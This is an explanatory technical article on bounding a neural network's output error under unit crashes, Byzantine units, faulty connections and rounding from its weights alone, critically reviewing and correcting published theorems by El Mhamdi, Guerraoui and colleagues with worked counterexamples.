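# Predicting a neural network's fault tolerance from its weights, without its training data

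## What is fault tolerance in a neural network, and why predict it without data?

Fault tolerance is a system's ability to keep giving acceptable results after some of its parts fail. In an artificial neural network, the parts are the neurons, also called units, and the weighted connections between them. On an ordinary computer, these exist only as numbers in memory. In neuromorphic hardware, each neuron is a separate physical circuit, so one can burn out while the rest keep working. Engineers who put such a network into a satellite or a flight controller need to know beforehand how much damage it can tolerate. *On The Robustness of a Neural Network* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2017) proposes predicting this from the network's weights, without its training data and without testing each combination of failed neurons.

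### The network and its faults

A feed-forward network passes numbers in one direction, layer by layer, from input to output. Each unit multiplies every value it receives by the weight of the connection, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function φ to the result:

y = φ(w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + b)

Here y₁, y₂ and so on are the outputs of the previous layer. In the 2017 model, the network's final output is one more weighted sum, with no activation function after it. Training adjusts the weights and biases over many examples, and afterwards they stay fixed.

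A wrong value passes through the activation function φ of every later layer, so the steepness of φ affects how large the error becomes. The Lipschitz constant K measures the maximum steepness. It is the smallest number for which |φ(a) − φ(b)| ≤ K|a − b| for all a and b. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), rises from 0 to 1 and is steepest at x = 0, where its slope is 1/4, so its K is 1/4. An error of 0.4 in a sigmoid unit's input sum therefore becomes an error of at most 0.1 in its output. The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so its K is 1 and it can pass an error on at full size.

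In *When Neurons Fail* (2017), El Mhamdi and Guerraoui took their two kinds of unit failure from the theory of distributed computing. A unit with a crash fault stops, and the other units then read its value as 0. A unit with a Byzantine fault sends an arbitrary wrong value. If that value were unbounded, no network would survive even one Byzantine fault, because a single unit in the last layer could push the output anywhere. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui therefore assume a limit on the value a connection can carry. Connections can also fail. A weight fault gives a stored weight a wrong value, and a dead connection is a weight fault in which that value is 0. In *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* (2019), El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues treat unit failure as a sub-type of weight failure, because a crash has the same effect as setting all of a unit's outgoing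 weights to 0.

Cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low voltage can all cause such faults by flipping stored bits, according to *PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on recovering from errors while training language models. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports that weights commonly get stuck at zero or one in memristive chips, which store them as electrical resistances. Faults also occur in large data centres. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports from Meta, Google and Alibaba of processors and AI accelerators that return wrong results in production without raising an error.

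The damage a fault does is its output error, the difference between the intact and faulty networks' outputs on the same input. Suppose the output sums three units with weights 2, −1 and 0.5, and the units send 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4 on some input. The intact output is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the first unit crashes, the output drops to −0.6, an error of 1.2. If the second crashes, the output rises to 1.4, an error of 0.8. If both crash, the output is 0.2 and the error is only 0.4, because the two losses partly cancel. On another input, the units would send different values and all three errors would change.

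Output error doesn't always reduce a classifier's accuracy, because the classifier chooses the class with the highest output. If a fault moves two outputs from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the decision stays the same. If the outputs start at 0.51 and 0.49, a shift of little more than 0.01 in each can reverse it. How much error a decision can tolerate depends on the margin, which is the gap between the two highest outputs. Measuring accuracy also requires correctly labeled inputs, whereas output error can be measured without labels by comparing the faulty network's outputs with those of the intact network.

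### Why a network tolerates any fault

A network can tolerate losing a unit only if it has more units than it needs. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui make this precise by defining a minimum size, the smallest number of units with which a network can approximate its target function to within an error ε. A network of exactly that size cannot tolerate a single crash, because if the remaining units still met the error bound, they would form a working network below the minimum size.

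A network can tolerate faults because designers usually give it more units than it needs, which is called over-provisioning. The number of surplus units normally can't be counted, because the minimum size depends on the target function, and training examples show that function only at a finite number of points. The two authors therefore express the surplus as accuracy. The network must stay within ε of the target, but while intact it comes within a smaller ε′. If ε is 0.10 and ε′ is 0.04, faults can move the output by up to 0.06 and the network will still meet the requirement. This difference is the error budget, and it can't be calculated from the weights alone.

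Extra units alone don't make a network fault tolerant, however. El-Mhamdi and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with two extreme one-layer networks. For example, suppose each network has 100 units that all send 1 and crash independently with a probability of 1%. One network averages the units, giving each a weight of 0.01. The other gives one unit a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Both output 1 when no units crash, and both lose 0.01 on average to crashes. The averaging network almost always loses close to that amount (standard deviation 0.01), while the other has a 1% chance of losing its entire output and otherwise loses nothing (standard deviation 0.1). The largest weight distinguishes the two networks (0.01 versus 1), but the mean weight doesn't, since it is 0.01 in both.

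Engineers had studied fault tolerance in neural networks for decades before 2017, partly in the hope of building neural chips. *Limits to the fault-tolerance of a feedforward neural network with learning*, an early study with an example from character recognition, found that networks tolerate faults only if they are trained with a suitable learning scheme, although many engineers had assumed that they do so by nature. In 1992 Neti, Schneider and Young made fault tolerance a goal of optimisation, though only against the loss of a single unit. In the same year *A Note on the Complexity of Reliability in Neural Networks* (Berman, Parberry and Schnitger, 1992) showed that a network can withstand random malicious faults if its number of units grows log-linearly (somewhat faster than in proportion) and each unit can have as many incoming connections as necessary. Phatak and Koren showed in 1995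 that anything less than threefold replication leaves a network vulnerable to some single fault. *Analysis of Fault Tolerance in Artificial Neural Networks* (Piuri, 2001) tested the assumption of natural fault tolerance by injecting faults into simulated networks that sorted patterns into six classes. A faulty weight did little harm, but a faulty unit did much more, especially in networks close to the minimum size. Oddly, the error from a faulty unit in the input layer rose again in the largest networks. Retraining the damaged network hid nearly all the effect of weight faults, but some of the effect of unit faults remained. Piuri also derived equations for when a network masks a fault, but recommended simulation because the equations were too laborious to solve for any but very simple networks.

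### What testing can and cannot settle

Testing every possible combination of failures by simulation would take too many runs. El Mhamdi and colleagues consider a neuromorphic chip with 150 units that must work in a satellite for ten years, during which solar radiation may destroy up to 50 of them. There are about 2 × 10⁴⁰ ways to choose which 50 fail, and each leaves a different network that would have to be run on every possible input. Losses of fewer than 50 nearly double the count, and these must be tested too because crashes can cancel one another. At about 50 microseconds a run, the speed El Mhamdi and colleagues report for their own small networks, testing a single input would take 10³⁶ seconds, whereas the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old. They note that for IBM's chip with a million units, the number of runs would exceed the number of atoms in the observable universe.

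Their own experiments had the same problem. Measuring the effect of up to five crashes among 48 units on the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, took about 10¹¹ runs and two months of computing. Eight crashes would have taken more than four months even on 100 processor cores. The 60,000 images are also only a tiny fraction of those the network could receive.

In 2019, El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved that calculating a network's expected output error under independent random crashes, to within a constant tolerance, is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm can do it for every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size.

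Engineers can still test a network by sampling faults and inputs at random, though. If the outputs stay within a known range, the precision of the estimated average error depends on the number of draws and hardly at all on how many combinations exist. Designers already test this way. *Safe-NEureka* (2026), a paper on a fault-tolerant AI accelerator for satellites, reports 100,000 simulations for each scenario, each with one random fault. With that many draws, the standard error of a measured failure rate is at most 0.16 percentage points. Detailed simulations can still take a lot of computing time. The tests in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which injected faults into individual logic gates of a graphics processor, took over three million simulator hours.

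Sampling fails when the engineer needs to know the worst case. If 100,000 random draws found no harmful combination, the engineer could conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 are harmful. Among 2 × 10⁴⁰ combinations, about 6 × 10³⁵ could still be harmful. The number of combinations is therefore a strong reason to want a proof about the worst case, but a much weaker reason to want a formula for the average.

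### Working without the data

The case for a formula that also covers the average rests more on the difficulty of getting test inputs. A random test needs inputs like those the network will receive in use, and an assessor may have none. Medical records may be too private to share, a company may treat its training set as a trade secret, and an outside body that checks a finished chip may receive only the network. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe an owner of three equally accurate networks who will not disclose the training data and asks: "can you tell me which of the three will tolerate more crashes". They published code that estimates the error from a network's weights, without using the training set or even knowing the task.

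In a data-free assessment, the assessor has every weight and bias, the architecture, and a declared range of input values (for instance, each pixel lies between 0 and 1), but no real inputs or labels. The range matters most for ReLU networks, because a ReLU unit's output has no upper limit unless the inputs are bounded, while a sigmoid unit's output never exceeds 1. The assessor can also run the network on made-up points from the declared range. However, averaging over random pixel values means averaging over visual noise, and a network that reads handwriting may not react to faults in the same way on noise as on handwriting.

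How much the missing data matters depends on what the network's owner wants to know. Estimating the error means producing a number close to the one a measurement would give, so a method for doing this is tested by comparing predicted and measured errors in absolute terms. A method that returns 20 when the true error is 0.02 fails this test.

The method may still rank networks well. If a second network has a true error of 0.05 and the method returns 50, its predictions for both networks are a thousand times too high but in the right order, and the owner of the three networks asked only for the order. Testing the ranking fairly requires comparing many networks, preferably of similar accuracy, and counting the pairs that the method puts in the wrong order. A close match between prediction and measurement on one network isn't evidence that the method ranks networks well.

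Certifying fault tolerance requires a proof that the error stays within a stated limit for every fault combination and every input under consideration. Successful tests can't establish this, however many there are, and a single counterexample disproves it. A certificate can overestimate the error and still be valid, but it is useful only if the overestimate is below the limit.

El Mhamdi and colleagues wanted to do all of this with a single formula, built from the layer sizes, the weights and powers of K. They used it to estimate the error and proposed it for answering the owner's question about ranking. They also stated theorems under which a network is guaranteed to tolerate the faults if the formula's value stays within the network's error budget.

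## How do weights and Lipschitz constants bound the output error?

The 2017 formula bounds the output error by taking the worst case at each step from the failed unit to the output. A crashed unit causes an initial error no larger than the largest value it could have sent. Each connection multiplies the error by a weight, each later activation function multiplies it by at most its Lipschitz constant K, and each unit adds up the errors that reach it. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui call the result the forward error propagation, or Fep, and El Mhamdi and colleagues call it Erf. The derivation is sound for crash faults, but the versions for Byzantine units and faulty connections contain mistakes that can make the bound too low.

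### One hidden layer

In a network with one hidden layer (a layer of units between the inputs and the output), the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. Each crash removes one term from this sum, so the output error after f crashes is the absolute value of the sum of the f missing terms.

The absolute value of a sum is never more than the sum of the absolute values (the triangle inequality), so the bound ignores any cancelling between the missing terms. It then gives every missing term the largest size that any term could have, C × w_m. Here C is the largest absolute value a unit can send, and w_m is the largest absolute weight between the hidden layer and the output. The result is:

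output error ≤ f × C × w_m

If the three units in the earlier example, with output weights 2, −1 and 0.5, are sigmoid units, then C is 1 and the bound for one crash is 2. The worst single crash in that example caused an error of 1.2. For two crashes the bound is 4, but no input can cause an error that large, because only one of the weights is as large as 2. The worst pair to lose is the first and third units, which can cause an error of at most 2.5.

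El Mhamdi and Guerraoui turn the bound into a guarantee by comparing it with the error budget, ε − ε′. The network tolerates any f crashes if f × C × w_m is at most that budget. For example, a one-layer sigmoid network with a budget of 0.06 and a largest weight of 0.01 tolerates any six crashes.

### Adding layers

If the network has a second hidden layer and f_1 units crash in the first, the argument above shows that the sum each second-layer unit receives is wrong by at most f_1 C_1 w_m^(2), where w_m^(2) is the largest absolute weight on the connections into the second layer. The bias doesn't affect this error because it is the same in the intact and faulty networks. The activation function multiplies the error by at most K, so the output of each working second-layer unit is wrong by at most K f_1 C_1 w_m^(2).

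If f_2 of the N_2 units in the second layer have crashed too, N_2 − f_2 units still pass the first layer's error on. In the worst case all of them have the largest output weight, w_m^(3), and all their errors push the output in the same direction. The crashed second-layer units contribute an error of their own, just as in the one-layer case. The output error is therefore at most

(N_2 − f_2) w_m^(3) K f_1 C_1 w_m^(2) + f_2 C_2 w_m^(3)

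Every further layer repeats this step. Let D_l be the largest possible error in the sum that a unit in layer l + 1 receives. It follows from the previous layer's value:

D_l = w_m^(l+1) × [f_l C_l + (N_l − f_l) K D_(l−1)], starting from D_0 = 0

The first term in the brackets comes from units that crash in layer l, and the second from working units that pass on earlier errors. If the network has L hidden layers and the output counts as layer L + 1, then D_L is the limit on the output error. Writing it out in full gives the worst-case propagation bound:

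output error ≤ Σ (l = 1 to L) C_l f_l K^(L−l) w_m^(L+1) ∏ (l′ = l+1 to L) (N_l′ − f_l′) w_m^(l′)

Σ adds up one term for each hidden layer. ∏ multiplies the factors of all hidden layers after layer l, and it equals 1 for the last hidden layer because no hidden layers follow it. The last column of the table gives the values for a small example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L | number of hidden layers | 2 |
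| N_l | number of units in layer l | N_1 = N_2 = 2 |
| f_l | number of crashed units in layer l | f_1 = 1, f_2 = 0 |
| C_l | largest absolute value that a unit in layer l can send in the intact network | C_1 = 1 |
| K | steepest slope of the activation function | 1 (ReLU) |
| w_m^(l) | largest absolute weight on the connections into layer l | w_m^(2) = 1 |
| w_m^(L+1) | largest absolute weight on the connections into the output | w_m^(3) = 1 |

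In the example, both first-layer units send 1. In the second layer, unit A gives both inputs a weight of 1, and unit B gives both a weight of 0. The output weights are 1 for A and 0 for B, and all biases are 0. A therefore receives 1 + 1 = 2 and sends 2, B sends 0, and the output is 2. If one first-layer unit crashes, A receives only 1 and the output drops to 1, an error of 1.

The bound is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 2, twice the actual error. The factor of 2 is N_2, the number of second-layer units that might pass the error on. Only one of them does, since the other receives nothing from the crashed unit and has no influence on the output. The formula counts both units because it uses only the largest weight of each layer. The absolute-value path bound, which El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved in 2019 with much the same recursion, uses the individual weights and gives exactly 1 here.

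El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's published proof derives the same formula by induction, but the line that adds a layer mistakenly omits the weight between the new layer and the output. The weight reappears in the next line, and the recursion for D_l confirms that it belongs there. For a network with several outputs, such as a digit classifier with ten, the bound applies to each output separately.

### How the bound changes with depth, width and the number of faults

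Each layer that an error crosses multiplies it by up to K(N − f)w_m. With 100 working units, a largest weight of 0.1 and K = 1/4, this factor is 2.5, so the bound grows about 39-fold over four such layers. If the largest weight were 0.02, the factor would be 0.5 and the bound would shrink with every layer. In the formula, the effect of depth reverses where K(N − f)w_m equals 1, although El Mhamdi and colleagues place the reversal at K = 1. Even with a small K, then, the bound can grow with depth if the layers are wide or the weights large.

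In their 2019 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues simplify the formulas by setting K to 1 and moving its effect into the weights. They divide the weights by K in a footnote, but they should multiply. A sigmoid unit with K = 1/4 behaves like a unit with K = 1 that receives a quarter of the input sum, so dividing by 1/4 would make every weight 16 times too large.

Adding units also increases the bound if the weights stay the same. This casts doubt on a corollary in which El Mhamdi and Guerraoui claim that, for any target function and any number of faults per layer, some network tolerates those faults. Their proof keeps each layer's largest weight fixed and relies on making the layers large enough, but this increases the bound for a network with several layers.

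The claim itself is correct, which can be shown by replacing every unit with r identical copies and dividing the weights of their outgoing connections by r. The new network computes the same function, and in the bound, the larger number of units in each layer cancels against the smaller weights. But each fault now affects only one of r copies, so for a fixed number of faults the bound approaches 0 as r grows. Over-provisioning lowers the bound only if the weights are spread across the extra units in this way.

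The bound can fall when more units crash, because a crashed unit no longer passes on errors from earlier layers. In a sigmoid network with two units in its second layer, w_m^(2) = 8 and w_m^(3) = 1, one first-layer crash gives a bound of 1/4 × 2 × 8 = 4. If a second-layer unit crashes as well, the bound is 2 + 1 = 3. If the largest acceptable output error is 3.5, the two crashes together meet the limit but the first alone does not. An engineer who wants to allow for up to a given number of crashes must therefore check every smaller number too, or replace N − f with N, which gives a slightly higher bound that never falls as crashes increase.

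### Where the constant C comes from

For crash faults, C_l is the largest absolute value that a unit in layer l can send in the intact network, since a crash can change the unit's output by at most that much. For sigmoid and hyperbolic tangent units, C_l is 1 whatever the weights and inputs, because their outputs never exceed 1 in absolute value. *When Neurons Fail* covers bounded functions such as these and uses a single C for the whole network.

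ReLU has no upper limit, so C_l depends on the network, and El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore give each layer its own constant. The small example needs separate constants because its first-layer units output 1, while the first unit of its second layer outputs 2. If that second-layer unit crashes, the network's output falls from 2 to 0. With C_2 = 2, the bound is 2, which equals the actual error. Using the first layer's value of 1 instead would give a bound of 1, which is too low.

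For a ReLU network, C_l can be calculated from the declared input range and the weights and biases up to layer l. Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1. A first-layer unit's sum is largest when the inputs with positive weights are 1 and those with negative weights are 0. Its maximum output is therefore the bias plus all the positive weights, or 0 if that total is negative. The calculation for a second-layer unit is the same, except that each positive weight is multiplied by the maximum output of the corresponding first-layer unit. Later layers follow in the same way. The largest result in each layer is a safe value for C_l, but it may be higher than necessary because the units may not all be able to reach their limits on the same set of inputs.

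In a footnote, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest setting C for ReLU to the diameter of the input space times the Lipschitz constant. This omits the weights. A ReLU unit with a weight of 10 on a single input between 0 and 1 can output 10, but this formula gives a C of 1, so a bound that uses it could be ten times too low.

The bound thus depends on the biases through C, although they cancel in the rest of the derivation. C can also depend on K. If a ReLU has slope K instead of 1 and all biases are 0, the values in layer l grow in proportion to K^l. Multiplying this by the K^(L−l) in the formula gives K^L for every layer, so the power of K in this network's bound doesn't depend on where the crash happens, although it appears to in the formula.

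### What "tight" means

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui describe their bounds as tight. An upper bound is tight if some case reaches it or comes arbitrarily close to it. The small example reaches its bound if all the weights into the second layer and the output are changed to 1. Both second-layer units then send 2, and the output is 4. If one first-layer unit crashes, both second-layer units send 1 and the output is 2. The output error is 2, the same as the bound.

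The original example and this one have the same layer sizes, largest weights, K and C_1, so any formula that uses only these numbers must give at least 2 for a first-layer crash to be valid for both networks. An engineer can't use tightness in this sense to judge how close the bound is to the error of a particular trained network. In the original example, the bound is twice the error. Adding 98 more units with weights of 0 to the second layer would raise the bound to 100 and leave the error at 1.

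The one-layer proof of tightness assumes a very unfavourable situation. On some input, the intact network must already be almost ε′ away from the target, and the crashes must push its output further in the same direction. All the crashed units must also have the largest weight and send values close to 1. Some networks allow this, but the network with weights 2, −1 and 0.5 doesn't allow it for two crashes, because only one of its units has the largest weight. A network may therefore tolerate more faults than the condition permits, although meeting the condition does guarantee tolerance.

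With several layers of sigmoid units, the actual error can't reach the bound, because a sigmoid has its steepest slope, 1/4, at only one point. If a sigmoid's input sum changes by 4, the bound allows its output to change by 1, but the largest possible change is 0.76, from 0.12 to 0.88. If the sum changes by 12, the bound allows a change of 3, although a sigmoid's output can never change by more than 1. The actual error can approach the bound only when the errors entering the later layers are very small.

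According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, the 2017 bound is tight for networks with the fewest neurons. In the extreme case of one unit per layer, the largest weight is also the only one, and errors have only one path to the output. With wider layers, the formula can count more errors that don't occur.

The same paper connects the formula to a common bound on a network's sensitivity to its input, the product of one norm per weight matrix. One such norm, the infinity norm, is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one unit. El-Mhamdi and colleagues equate it with the number of units times w_m, but they do so by redefining w_m as the largest average of the absolute weights into any one unit. The 2017 factor, which takes w_m as the single largest weight, is never smaller than the norm and is often larger. For example, if the output weights are 1 and 0, the norm is 1 and the 2017 factor is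 2.

Multiplying the norms of a network's layers gives a loose upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) compares several upper bounds and finds this plain product the least accurate. Researchers still use it because it is simple and always valid. For example, *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (2026) derives a network's sensitivity by multiplying across layers in the same way, but uses spectral norms (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) instead of largest weights.

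El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case bound is too pessimistic for average conditions, where they replace the largest weight in each layer with the layer's mean absolute weight.

### Byzantine units

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui prove that a network cannot tolerate a single Byzantine unit if that unit's value has no limit. Their proof uses a unit in the last hidden layer, which feeds directly into the output sum. The unit must have a nonzero output weight to do harm, but every network that computes something has at least one such unit.

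However, the effect of a faulty unit depends on its layer. In a network with two sigmoid layers, a Byzantine unit in the first layer can output a value of a billion and still change each second-layer unit's output by no more than 1. The output error then stays below N_2 × w_m^(3). ReLU units don't limit the error this way, because they pass on large positive inputs unchanged.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui write C for the largest absolute value that a connection from a Byzantine unit can carry, a limit they base on research into biological synapses. For Byzantine units, they replace the largest normal output in the crash formula with C.

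Redoing the first step of their proof shows that this substitution is wrong. A faulty unit sends y + λ instead of y, where λ is its deviation from the correct value, so the output changes by the unit's weight times λ. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui instead write this change as the weight times y + λ, and then apply the limit C to y + λ. A crashed unit sends 0, so their expression would give an output error of 0 for every crash.

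The mistake can make the bound too low. Suppose two sigmoid units each send 0.9 through an output weight of 0.5, so the network's output is 0.9, and let the connections carry values from −1 to 1. If one unit turns Byzantine and sends −1, the output changes by 0.95, to 0.45 − 0.5 = −0.05, but the published bound is 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. With an error budget of 0.6, the network would meet the theorem's condition for tolerating this fault even though the error exceeds the budget.

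A unit that should send y and instead sends −C deviates by C + y. The correct constant for layer l is therefore C + C_l, or C + 1 for sigmoid units. In the example this gives a bound of 2 × 0.5 = 1, which covers the error of 0.95. The rest of the derivation stays the same. The published constant is valid if faulty units can send only values between 0 and C, and C is at least the largest normal output.

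In the abstract of another version of the paper, El Mhamdi and Guerraoui state the Byzantine bound in terms of the "maximum error value of failing neurons", which suggests they may have intended C to mean the largest deviation. The formula is correct under that reading. In the technical report, however, C is explicitly a limit on the transmitted value, so an engineer who took C from a chip's voltage range would get a bound that is too low, by a factor of almost 2 in this example.

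### Faulty connections

A faulty connection changes the sum that one unit receives. If the sum changes by at most λ, that unit's output changes by at most Kλ, and the error then spreads as before. If a stored weight in a sigmoid network changes, λ is at most the size of that change, because the value on the connection never exceeds 1.

El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derive the same factor Kλ, but they make a counting error when they apply it to the whole network. Their formula for unit faults contains N − f, the number of units still working in a layer. In their theorem on connections, they still subtract f from the number of units, even though f is now the number of faulty connections into the layer. A unit with a faulty incoming connection still passes errors to the next layer, so it should be counted.

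The consequences are worst at the output, which counts as a layer with one unit. A single faulty connection into it makes N − f equal to 0, which removes the errors of all earlier connections from the formula. In the version of the small example where all weights are 1, the output is 4. Cutting one connection between the first and second layers makes one second-layer unit send 1 instead of 2. Cutting the other second-layer unit's connection to the output then reduces the output to 1, an error of 3. No connection carries more than 2, so C is 2 and the theorem's bound is 0 + 2 = 2, which is less than the actual error. Counting all the units gives 2 + 2 = 4, which is a valid bound.

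The theorem also uses C inconsistently. In the lemma it depends on, C limits the error after the connection's weight has been applied. The theorem multiplies by that weight again, as if C referred to the value before weighting. When weights are below 1, this extra multiplication can also make the bound too low. It is safest to work out λ for the fault in question and leave out the extra weight.

### Rounding, late signals and convolutional networks

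Reduced precision affects every unit slightly instead of a few units severely. If each unit in layer l sends a value that is wrong by at most λ_l, the recursion changes only in that λ_l replaces C_l and all N_l units contribute. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui propose this version for judging how much accuracy a chip loses when its designers save memory by storing fewer digits.

For example, a sigmoid network might have two hidden layers of 100 units, with a largest weight of 0.1 on the connections into the second layer and the output. If each unit rounds its output to the nearest multiple of 1/256, the rounding error is at most 1/512, or about 0.002. Rounding in the second layer can then change the network's output by up to 0.002 × 100 × 0.1, or about 0.02. Errors from the first layer also pass through the second, where the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant is 1/4, so they can add up to 0.02 × 100 ×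 0.1 × 1/4, or about 0.05. The total error is at most about 0.07, and this bound doubles with each bit of precision removed.

This formula is correct if the units round their outputs. The published proof, however, places the error in the input sum, before the activation function, so every term would need another factor of K. For ordinary sigmoids, that factor would make the bound four times smaller, so the published bound still holds. For ReLU, the factor makes no difference. If K is above 1, the published bound would be too low for errors in the sum.

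El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also use the crash bound to speed up networks whose units work at different speeds. Once a unit has received enough signals from the previous layer, it can treat the missing values as 0 and signal the slow units to reset. The slow units then have the same effect on the rest of the network as crashed ones. If the bound allows f crashes in a layer, the next layer can therefore proceed without that layer's f slowest signals, and the output will stay within the error budget.

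El Mhamdi and Guerraoui expect a less restrictive bound for convolutional networks, in which each unit reads only a small patch of the previous layer and all patches share the same weights. The bound improves because fewer errors can reach each unit. If each unit reads a patch of 3 × 3 units from a layer of 10,000, at most nine errors can enter its sum, so the recursion can use a factor of 9 where the general formula has about 10,000. They argue that the largest weight need only be taken over a single patch, but this doesn't change the bound, because with shared weights the largest weight in one patch is also the largest in the layer.

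## Does the bound survive when largest weights are replaced by averages?

A single unusually large weight can inflate the worst-case bound, so El Mhamdi and colleagues replace each layer's largest weight with the layer's mean absolute weight. They claim that the result, Erf_av, is still an upper bound on the average output error, and that it can be used without the training set to predict a network's robustness to an average crash. Erf_av is an upper bound for networks with one hidden layer, but their proof contains a mistake for deeper networks, where Erf_av can be far below the true average error.

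### The two theorems

The theorems average over both crashes and inputs. The number of crashes in each layer is fixed, and every set of that many units is equally likely to fail. The difference between two functions F and G is measured by the L¹ norm:

‖F − G‖ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The integral runs over all possible inputs. If each input value lies between 0 and 1, the integral is an average in which every input counts equally. For a wider range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255, it must be divided by the volume of the input space to give an average.

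The first theorem covers networks with one hidden layer. Such a network tolerates f crashes on average if

f × C × w_av ≤ ε − ε′

Here w_av is the mean absolute output weight. "On average" means that the expected distance between the faulty network and the target function is at most ε.

The second theorem extends this to L hidden layers:

expected output error ≤ Σ (l = 1 to L) C_l f_l K^(L−l) w_av^(L+1) ∏ (l′ = l+1 to L) (N_l′ − f_l′) w_av^(l′)

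This formula replaces the largest weight in the worst-case formula with w_av^(l), the mean absolute value of all the weights into layer l. El Mhamdi and colleagues call it a finer upper bound because it is smaller. A smaller bound is better only if it stays above the error, and whether it does depends on the second theorem.

### Why averages work for one hidden layer

If f of N units crash at random, each unit has a probability of f/N of being among them. A crash of unit i changes the output by at most C|w_i|. By the triangle inequality, the expected output error is therefore at most

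(f/N) × C × (|w_1| + … + |w_N|) = f × C × w_av

The network with output weights 2, −1 and 0.5 has a mean absolute weight of about 1.17, so with C = 1 its expected error for one crash is at most 1.17. On the input used earlier, the three possible crashes cause errors of 1.2, 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.73. The first error exceeds 1.17, but the theorem limits only the average.

The bound holds even if units don't fail independently, as when a defect destroys several neighbouring units at once, provided every unit is equally likely to fail. It could be too low if units with large weights failed more often than others. The bound also holds on each input separately, because C is the largest value a unit can send on any input. So it applies to an average over real images as well as to one over all possible pixel values.

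The published proof is less direct. It averages the weights separately from the units' outputs, which would give too low a result if the units with the largest weights also had the largest outputs. The mistake does no harm here because the next line of the proof replaces every output with C.

But an average can hide a serious risk. With an error budget of 0.06, the theorem allows six crashes in either of the two 100-unit networks described earlier. The averaging network then loses exactly 0.06, while the network that relies on a single unit has a 6% chance of losing its entire output.

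### Where the proof for several layers fails

The proof adds one layer at a time, treating each unit in the new layer as the output of a smaller network for which the theorem already holds. The limit on that unit's error should then depend on the unit's row average, which is the mean absolute value of its incoming weights (one row of the layer's weight matrix). The published proof instead uses the mean over the whole layer.

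It then multiplies this error by the mean outgoing weight, as if the weights into a unit were unrelated to the weights out of it. That is wrong if the units with the largest incoming weights also have the largest outgoing weights, because those units receive the largest errors and pass them on most strongly.

The small two-layer example is enough to disprove the theorem, although this counterexample isn't in the published papers. Both first-layer units send 1, all of unit A's weights are 1, and all of unit B's are 0. For one first-layer crash, the estimate works out as follows:

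- mean weight into the second layer: (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.5
- mean weight into the output: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5
- estimate: C_1 × f_1 × K × N_2 × w_av^(2) × w_av^(3) = 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

The actual error is 1 whichever first-layer unit crashes, so the expected error is also 1, twice the supposed upper bound.

Because the theorem also averages over inputs, this is a counterexample only if the first-layer units send 1 on every input, which they do if their incoming weights are 0 and their biases are 1. The intact network then has a constant output, but the theorem also fails for networks whose output varies with the input. Suppose both first-layer units pass on a single input x between 0 and 1, and the second layer has 99 units like B instead of one. The intact output is 2x, and crashing one first-layer unit reduces it to x, so the error is x, which averages 0.5 over all inputs.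 The mean weights into the second layer and the output are both 0.01, so the estimate is 1 × 100 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01, fifty times too low.

More layers make the discrepancy worse. If A's value passes through another 100-unit layer in which only one unit has nonzero weights, both equal to 1, the error stays the same but the estimate falls to 0.0001. So no fixed safety factor can correct the estimate for all networks.

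### When the estimate is too low

For two hidden layers and crashes only in the first, the size of the discrepancy can be written down exactly. Let r_j be the row average of second-layer unit j, and let v_j be its absolute output weight. The one-layer argument limits the expected error in unit j's input sum to f_1 C_1 r_j. The activation function multiplies this by at most K, and the output weight multiplies it by v_j. Adding up the units gives

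expected output error ≤ f_1 C_1 K × (r_1v_1 + … + r_Nv_N) = f_1 C_1 K N_2 × mean(r × v)

The published formula has mean(r) × mean(v) where this one has mean(r × v). Subtracting the first from the second gives the covariance of r and v, which is positive if units with large incoming weights tend to have large outgoing weights. The published formula is a valid bound if the covariance is zero or negative, but it may be too low if the covariance is positive. In the example, mean(r × v) is 0.5 and mean(r) × mean(v) is 0.25.

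Swapping the two output weights in the example makes the estimate too high instead of too low. The output then depends only on B, which receives nothing from the first layer, so a first-layer crash causes no error. The layer averages don't change, so the estimate is still 0.5, halfway between the two networks' true errors of 1 and 0. More generally, the estimate equals the average of the correct limit over all ways of assigning the output weights to the second-layer units. It is therefore a reasonable guess for networks whose weights in successive layers are unrelated, such as randomly generated ones.

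Training can create such a relationship. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 2 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. Because of this symmetry, gradient descent with very small steps changes the sum of the squares of the unit's incoming weights and bias by the same amount as the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. If training makes a unit's outgoing weights larger, its incoming weights or bias must grow too. The initial random weights may obscure this pattern, particularly in wide layers, but the pattern is a reason to expect a positive covariance in trained networks.

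### A valid bound based on averages

Replacing the average over each whole layer with the layer's largest row average, written a_m^(l) for the weights into layer l, repairs the theorem. In the example, the row averages in the second layer are 1 for A and 0 for B, so a_m^(2) is 1. The output has one row, with an average of 0.5. The repaired bound is 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the expected error.

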